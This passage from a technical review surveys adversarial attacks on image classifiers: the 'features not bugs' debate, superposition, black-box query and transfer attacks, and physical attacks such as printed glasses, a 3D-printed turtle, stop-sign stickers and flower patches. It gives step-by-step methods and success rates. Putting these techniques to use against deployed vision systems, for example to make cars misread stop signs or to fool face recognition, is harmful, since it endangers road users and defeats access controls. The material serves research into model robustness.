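One version of the experiment assigned each image a wrong class at random. The other always assigned the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". Both were run on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with animals grouped into nine broad classes. The perturbation budget for ImageNet was 3.

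| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from the nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A model that had learned from the visible animals in the second version would score even lower, because it would label every cat as a deer. The new models must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target class.

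This would also explain transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. Two models trained on similar data would learn many of the same fragile patterns. To test this, Ilyas and his co-authors trained five architectures on the next-class images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored best on ordinary test images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. This result matches the theory's prediction, though five architectures is a small sample.

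They then tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They started with a model that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with their correct labels. For each original photograph, they took an unrelated one and altered it until this robust model's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a model with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the training data therefore greatly improved accuracy under attack, though creating that data required a model that was already robust.

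### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the work. *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the experiment with perturbed images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether PGD might be adding faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier using only features he could prove were robust. With the random-label data, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features explain part of that result. With the next-class data, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The table's 43.7% for the next-class data is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than its 63.3% for the random-label data.

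Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that contain no such features. He modified PGD to push one ResNet18 towards the wrong class while keeping ten others correct. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. The rates for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own perturbations, the new model's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD.

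He also showed that a classifier can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it.

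In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) reports that a model trained on unaltered but completely mislabelled images can also work on ordinary ones, so the relabelling result is less specific to perturbations than it first appeared. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that these mislabelled images also pass on useful features. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a green picture of a horse "frog", a new model can learn the same association from that label. They accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred to other models nor taught a new model anything useful, which strengthens the link they had proposed between transfer and useful features.

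Shamir and colleagues explain the original experiment without appealing to features. In their account, perturbing the cats moves them just across the first network's boundary. The second network then fits its own boundary to the displaced images, and that boundary ends up in almost the same place as the first. They see the two accounts as compatible, but theirs leaves transfer as an open problem, and transfer provides the strongest evidence for shared fragile patterns.

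### Features packed into too few dimensions

Neither account explains much about what happens inside the network. One proposal concerns superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. Activating one feature then slightly activates those it overlaps with.

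Overlap between feature directions does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. For example, the direction for "truck" might overlap by 0.05 with the directions for each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of those features by 0.1 would raise the reading for "truck" by only 0.005, but activating all 100 by 0.1 each would raise it by 0.5.

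Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into those units, which is known as superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

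Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a layer's activity into individual features, reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Both findings fit superposition, but the first would also fit the account based on fragile data patterns, since a network that has discarded those patterns has fewer features to reconstruct.

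Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained a network to pick which of several groups of numbers had the largest total, so they could always compute the right answer after a perturbation. The network had to pass the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps in that layer, and PGD found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means an identical direction). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

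The training data determined how the features overlapped. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. Linking the inputs in pairs raised transfer to 33%. Linking them all in a fixed cycle made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and transfer reached 98%.

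The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, and tested whether overlaps in the last layer predicted how a perturbation would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, but such a network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks with no narrow layer, it rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they strengthened weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

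### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

If perturbations contain real information about the target class, people might respond to them a little too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed perturbations on models they could inspect, adapted the method to match the early stages of human vision, and showed the images to people for a limited time. Perturbations that transferred strongly between models also influenced people's answers. This partly supports the idea that models and people respond to a few of the same patterns, but it doesn't mean that an ordinary perturbation would mislead someone with unlimited time to look.

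*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a different test, in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. But people with normal vision could predict a machine's mistake without being prone to it themselves, so this is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than if they had made the same mistake.

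### Data, architecture or training method

On the linear account, the weakness comes mainly from the architecture, because networks consist largely of near-linear operations on very many inputs, so a different dataset would not remove it. In the dimpled manifold model, it comes from the training method, which fits the boundary closely around the thin surface on which photographs lie. Salvatore and colleagues also attribute it to training, which can shrink the region a network assigns to each class. Superposition depends on the architecture, which limits the number of dimensions; the data, which affect how features overlap; and settings such as weight decay, which can pack the features more tightly.

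Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to fragile patterns in the data combined with a training method that rewards only accuracy. Their experiments suggest that neither is solely responsible, since adversarial training on the original images produces a much more robust model, and so does ordinary training on altered images. Nakkiran's example with black and white squares shows that memorising wrong labels can be enough to cause the weakness.

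The evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data is strongest for transfer, where a perturbation made against one network also fools another. Transfer matters most for products built on the same public datasets. Nakkiran's perturbations lost nearly all their ability to fool other networks once he removed the patterns a new model could learn from. In Stevinson's synthetic task, changing only the structure of the data raised the transfer rate from 5% to 98%.

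## Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Companies rarely publish the weights of the models in their products. An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target, which may require no queries to the target. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out which changes help. This can take hundreds or thousands of queries.

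### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the winning label and has no large training set. Their method builds the surrogate and its training data together:

1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
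3. Train the surrogate on those labels.
4. Use the surrogate's gradient to find the direction in which its score for each image's label changes fastest, and make a new image by taking a small step that way.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The new images lie where the surrogate's output is changing, so the target's labels for them give much information about the target's boundaries. Surrogates trained on images made by adding random noise instead failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

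Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its users. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained the target model, which was 94.97% accurate. Their surrogate, which started from 150 other MNIST digits, was only 81.20% accurate. But when they used it to alter digits with FGSM at ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of them. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad instead, the surrogate was 67.00% accurate and the target misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. A surrogate can evidently be a poor copy of the target and still have decision boundaries in similar places.

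The same attack, using a simpler linear surrogate and 800 queries, fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of digits and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. The researchers had trained these MNIST models in their own accounts, so the results are weak evidence about either company's products. A perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large enough that the changes are easy to see.

Attacking through a surrogate worked better than a direct attack against one defence, adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit model on FGSM images with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. Perturbations computed from the model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for those computed on a surrogate. The training had made the model's gradients less useful to an attacker but had not moved its decision boundaries far enough to block the surrogate attack. Training with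 ε = 0.3 cut that attack's success rate to 1.31%.

In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks and reported that this way of building a surrogate fails on complex image tasks. An attacker who wants to fool a photo classifier usually starts from a pretrained model instead.

### Combining several public models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, downloaded five ImageNet classifiers and chose 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on one classifier fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. When the perturbations targeted a specific wrong label, no classifier gave that label to more than 4% of the images made using another classifier.

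Liu and colleagues then computed each perturbation on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. For a targeted attack, they minimised

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λ·d

Here pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the target class, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d is the size of the change. The objective rewards a high average probability, so the attack doesn't have to fool every network. With two equally weighted networks, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same first term, 0.69, as 0.5 and 0.5. In practice, λ was set to zero, and the optimiser's step size controlled the size of the change.

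| Network under attack | Targeted success, best single surrogate | Targeted success, other four networks | Untargeted success, other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The surrogates for attacks on a ResNet always included two other ResNets, which probably explains some of the higher targeted rates. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square size, on the 0 to 255 scale, of about 30 for the targeted ensemble attack and 17 for the untargeted one. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 would keep this size at 8 or below. Perturbations smaller than 2 fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

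The researchers also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They designed the perturbations without querying the service and knew nothing about its models or training data, and its list of labels differed from ImageNet's. Most of the untargeted images fooled it. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with four networks. Its labels were close to the intended class for 2% and 18% respectively. For example, it labelled an altered picture of a rosehip, aimed at "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether labels were close, so the 18% is approximate.

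### Why a chosen wrong class transfers less often

An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of its true class, and the boundary of that class is in similar places for different networks. Liu and colleagues checked this by moving one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. In the resulting plane, five networks' boundaries around the true class lined up well, even though the networks' gradients at the original photographs were almost at right angles to one another.

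A targeted attack has to reach one particular region beyond that edge. Far from the photograph, the networks disagreed about which wrong label applied. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so most target classes did not appear there. This also helps explain why a single gradient step rarely reaches a chosen class. When Liu and colleagues plotted a direction computed on four networks, the fifth network's region for the target class was in roughly the same place but much smaller.

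### Making perturbations transfer better

A perturbation can overfit its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. One remedy is momentum, in which each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. This reduces the influence of a quirk of the surrogate at any one point. Another is to resize, pad or shift the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises over shifted copies to fool models whose defences had resisted earlier transfer attacks.

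Suya and colleagues found that researchers often stop such attacks too early. A targeted attack combining momentum with input variation succeeded on less than 20% of images after the usual 40 steps, but on nearly 80% when it ran longer. The attack fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the gain. But more steps don't always help. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked at about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving.

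### How many directions two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the separate directions in which a small change fools a model. Around each image, they looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raised the loss by a required amount. If each must achieve at least a share α of the rise produced by following the gradient, then under a linear approximation there can be at most 1/α² of them, or 25 when α is one fifth.

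For two fully connected MNIST networks, where each value in one layer feeds every value in the next, they found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate. Of these, 24.87 also fooled the target, the source of the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions. Random combinations of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters and are much closer to real image classifiers, they found an average of only 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 also fooled the target. The ℓ2 budget was 5, well above the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow measured between the closest pair of different digits.

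*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) relies on the figure of 25 to argue that it may be impossible to test a system against every transferable attack. A count from two small networks that classify digits is weak support for that conclusion, though it may still be right.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' boundaries. When they moved a digit in an adversarial direction, it reached the surrogate's boundary at an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from there. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63. A perturbation that modestly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well.

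Perturbations do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, a pattern that only the quadratic model could use. Small changes could still fool each model, but perturbations made for one did not work on the other. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that perturbations transfer because both models have learned the same patterns.

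*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares perturbations to pixels with perturbations applied directly to a network's internal values. The pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers, but the internal ones showed little or no transfer, apart from occasional success at the first layer. Two networks receive the same pixels but arrange their internal features differently, so an internal change that fools one may not fool the other.

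### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the target's scores can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. Suppose an image has three values and the target gives "dog" a probability of 0.83 when the first value rises by 0.01, and 0.79 when it falls by 0.01. The slope for that value is about (0.83 − 0.79)/0.02 = 2. Repeating this for the other two values gives an estimate of the whole gradient in six queries.

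Estimating a single gradient for a standard ImageNet input would take 301,056 queries. *ZOO* (Pin-Yu Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of queries by estimating the slopes for only some of the values at each step, favouring the more important ones, and by searching over a smaller version of the perturbation.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the gradient-free attack that AutoAttack later adopted. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each raising or lowering a colour by the full budget ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, sets the perturbation of each colour inside it to +ε or −ε, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller.

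With ε = 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, successful untargeted attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. At most 0.3% of attacks failed within 10,000 queries. The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. Squares suit convolutional networks because a solid block fills many of their small filters at once. On ResNet-50, changing the same number of scattered pixels with random signs took 401 queries on average.

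### Following the boundary with labels alone

Some services return only a label, which usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. Their Boundary Attack repeatedly takes a random sideways step and then a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the model still gives the wrong label. The image gradually comes to resemble the original while staying just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

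The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, though far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see. In a small trial on Clarifai's brand and celebrity models, it worked but generally needed larger changes than on ImageNet classifiers.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the queries that the Boundary Attack throws away. From a point on the boundary, their program tries at least 100 tiny random steps and scores each one +1 if the model gives the wrong label or −1 if it gives the right one. It multiplies each step by its score and averages the results to estimate the gradient's direction. The program moves the image in that direction, returns to the boundary with a binary search between the new image and the original, and repeats.

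The table shows the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 gives a size of about 12.2.

| Queries per image | Boundary, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
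| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

The difference matters because services limit and charge for queries. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their paper. At that rate, 5,000 queries take under three minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A service could also notice thousands of nearly identical images from one customer.

### What the success rates assume

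Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data matches the target's. Each can change the result a great deal. They report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded.

Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, but Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for that case. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, and their version beat the earlier method. An attack that used only the label did better still in most cases, so researchers have not yet made good use of these partial scores.

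Suya and colleagues also found an unfair comparison in an earlier study, which had reported that its attack needed fewer queries than Square Attack. The study's attack used four surrogates, while Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates by trying transfer first and querying only for the images on which it failed. Square Attack's average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for the earlier study's attack, and it still succeeded on every image.

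Most of the transfer attacks in the survey use surrogates trained on the same data as the target, or on data from the same source. An attacker could do this if the developer used a public dataset. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that these attacks can succeed far less often without that overlap. They found no attack designed for someone with many images that only partly resemble the target's training data, though they consider this situation perhaps the most realistic.

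## Perturbations that survive printing and a camera

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sets the exact pixel values that reach the model. When the model's images come from a camera, the attacker can change only what is in front of it. The printer, the light and the camera all alter the perturbation, so a pattern that works in a file may have no effect on paper.

### What printing and photography do to a pattern

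Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles to a physical attack. The camera's distance and angle change, especially on a moving car, and so do light and weather. The attacker controls the object's surface but not the background, which most digital attacks also alter. A camera may not register very small differences in colour. Printers can produce only some colours, and don't reproduce even those exactly.

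Distance removes fine detail. Suppose a road sign is 200 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 5 metres. From 20 metres it is 50 pixels wide, so each pixel covers the area that a 4 × 4 block covered before. If a perturbation raised half the values in that block by 8 and lowered the other half by 8, the changes now average to zero.

### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of a perturbation survives printing and photographing. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Codes in the corners of each page let a program crop the pictures back to their original squares. The researchers held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light and did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

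They compared FGSM, which takes a single step, with two attacks that take many small steps. One moves the image away from the true class, and the other moves it towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Their "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The table shows the results for a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

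| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Small steps away from the true class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack worked best on image files but worst on photographs of printed images. With a budget of 4, it had almost no effect on the photographs. The network correctly classified 75.8% of those showing altered prints and 76.8% of those showing unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because many small steps produce subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values.

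The researchers then repeated the test using only pictures whose altered files had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. This lowered FGSM's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the rate for the least-likely-class attack to 87.5%. An attacker therefore can't tell from the network's confidence in a file whether the print will also fool the network.

Simulated distortions helped to identify the cause. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful images made by FGSM or by small steps away from the true class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of those made by the many-step attacks. The test was also lenient on the attacker, since the camera faced the page and any wrong label counted as a success.

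### Eyeglass frames made for one wearer

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made their first eyeglass frames for fooling face recognition in 2016. In a digital test that year, they fooled a network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, enough to obscure such a small change. Their 2019 paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, demonstrated frames that were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones.

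They therefore left the face alone and made large changes to the front of a pair of glasses, which took up about 6.5% of the picture. They searched for one pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting and tilting the frames slightly at each step. They also added two penalties to the loss. One discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly. The other, called the non-printability score, discourages colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a printable colour scores zero.

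Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. One of the two networks under attack could recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both reused layers from a public network trained on celebrities' faces. The networks failed to recognise the wearers in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one person needed larger frames to fool one of the networks.

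Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as two randomly assigned people. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the researchers required higher confidence for a match, as a real access system might, the success rates of those two attempts fell to zero, and that of a third fell from 88% to 48%.

### Averaging over random transformations

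A set of photographs covers only the conditions in which someone took them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, simulate the conditions instead. Their method, expectation over transformation or EOT, starts with a distribution T of changes that might happen between the object and the classifier, such as rotation, scaling, noise and changes in light. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a transformation t drawn from T turns x′ into t(x′), the picture that the classifier receives. For a target class c, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

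E[log P(c | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here E is the average over transformations drawn from T, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to the target. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ weights that difference.

For example, suppose T contains three views, and ignore the distance term. One pattern gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Another gives it 0.6 in every view. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.60, but its average logarithm is −1.54, compared with −0.51 for the second. The second pattern, which makes the target the top class in all three views, therefore scores higher under EOT.

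The program cannot compute the average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random sample of transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages them. If brightening a pixel helps the attack by 3 from the front and hurts it by 3 from the side, the two effects cancel, but a pixel that helps by 1 from both directions has an average gradient of 1, so the program changes it. An attack that works across many views usually needs a larger perturbation, and the size needed grows with the range of transformations.

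Athalye and colleagues first tested flat images. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class and used EOT with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale and brightness, shifts and noise. Inception v3 classified the pictures as their target classes 96.4% of the time over 1,000 new random transformations of each picture.

For a solid object, the attacker controls the texture, which is the colours on the object's surface. Once the pose and light are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The rendering can therefore be written as Mx + b, where x is the texture, and its gradient is easy to compute. The program calculates a new M and b for every pose. With 10 computer models of objects and 20 random targets for each, the average success rate was 83.4%, though it varied widely between cases.

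The researchers then printed two of these objects in colour, a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso". Because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next, they included random errors in each colour channel among the transformations. They also let the light range from half to double its normal strength. They took 100 photographs of each object:

| Printed object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
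|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 correctly identified unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The experiment showed that a perturbation can survive large changes in angle, but the researchers printed only two objects and had full access to the network. They also chose the camera positions by walking around the objects, so the percentages don't estimate success over a defined range of views. EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside T.

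### Stickers on a stop sign

Researchers disagreed in 2017 about whether such attacks mattered outside the laboratory. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues first argued from experiments that adversarial examples would rarely survive realistic changes of view. Athalye's group and Eykholt's group then produced examples that did. Lu and colleagues replied that Eykholt's altered stop signs did not fool current object detectors. Both sides had evidence, but about different systems. Eykholt's group had attacked classifiers that received a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector also has to find the sign.

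Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers by minimising the sum of the perturbation's size, its non-printability score, and the average loss for the target class over many pictures of the sign. They combined simulated changes with real photographs taken at different distances and angles, because simulation may miss some physical effects.

To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty favours changes in a few places, which showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then restricted the perturbation to those areas and gave it shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

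The researchers trained two classifiers on public road-sign datasets, one on pictures of US signs and the other on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), with US stop signs substituted for the German ones. The fixed-camera tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. For the moving tests, they filmed from a car travelling at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The attacks aimed to make the US classifier output a 45 speed limit and the German one an 80 speed limit.

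| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Targeted success, fixed camera | Targeted success, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates depended partly on careful cropping. The researchers cropped every picture by hand to match the ones used to compute the stickers. When they cropped more randomly, targeted success with the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively, which could be dangerous on a road.

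The method also worked on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, which labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as "phone" in nine of ten photographs.

### One patch for any scene

The frames, the turtle and the stickers each suit a particular face or object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed sticker that an attacker can place beside almost anything. They gave up on hiding the change and let the patch replace part of the picture completely. If A(p, x, l, t) is image x with patch p added at location l after transformation t, they look for the p that maximises

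E[log P(c | A(p, x, l, t))]

The average now covers images and locations as well as transformations, so the patch can't depend on one background. Like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the patch works on new images without further computation, but it doesn't have to alter every pixel.

In one demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a small printed patch next to the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, the researchers inserted a picture of a real toaster into ImageNet photographs, and the picture was much less effective than the patch at the same size. They suggest that a classifier that must give one label learns to pick the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

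Brown and colleagues also computed a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth, where it still worked but had to be larger than in a white-box attack. A printed patch fooled a phone app by another developer only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted its colours for printing, which may explain some of the weakness. They could disguise the patch as a tie-dye peace sign without losing much of its effect, but anyone looking at the scene would still notice it.

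### A flower found by searching a generator

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2021), Doan, Xue and colleagues at the University of Adelaide and Rutgers University looked for a patch that would pass as an everyday object. They chose flowers, which might appear on a shirt or a hat without arousing suspicion. They trained a generative adversarial network on 945 flower pictures from Google Images. In this kind of network, a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing flowers.

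The attack leaves the trained generator and the classifier unchanged, and searches for numbers that produce a useful flower:

1. Draw 128 random numbers and generate a flower from them.
2. Remove the flower's background and paste it into the lower right corner of a batch of pictures.
3. Compute the loss for the target class, minus a weighted loss for the true class.
4. Find the gradient of the result with respect to the 128 numbers, and move each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers it.
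5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and start again from new random numbers if no flower works well enough.
6. Test a promising flower on a separate set of pictures before accepting it.

Changing the generator's inputs instead of the patch's pixels keeps the patch looking like a flower. In the main experiments, the flowers covered 10% to 20% of the image.

One flower patch, computed on WideResNet50 with "pineapple" as the target, succeeded on 96 of the 100 ImageNet pictures used to find it and on 94.21% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Three other flowers, aimed at "custard apple", "artichoke" and "conch", had success rates between 94.14% and 95.13%. Doan and colleagues also tried the conch flower in nine positions, including the centre, and its success rate stayed between 91.76% and 96.52%. An attacker with full access to the network evidently needs very few pictures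 to find a patch that works on nearly all pictures.

The attack also worked on other datasets. On PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, a flower covering 20% of the picture made a fine-tuned version of a public face model identify people as Barack Obama up to 97.28% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a flower designed to produce the label "car" succeeded 90.12% of the time.

The researchers showed 250 people a mixture of patches and asked which ones looked natural. The flowers received an average of 90% of the possible votes, compared with 12% for Brown and colleagues' patches. In a second survey, real flower pictures scored 97.2% and the generated ones 89.6%. Participants judged each patch by itself, so the surveys don't show whether people would overlook a large flower stuck to a road sign.

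The main drawback of the disguise is size, because the flowers worked well only when they covered more than about a tenth of the picture. When Doan and colleagues also let the generator's weights change, they obtained effective patches covering only 2%, but these no longer looked like flowers.

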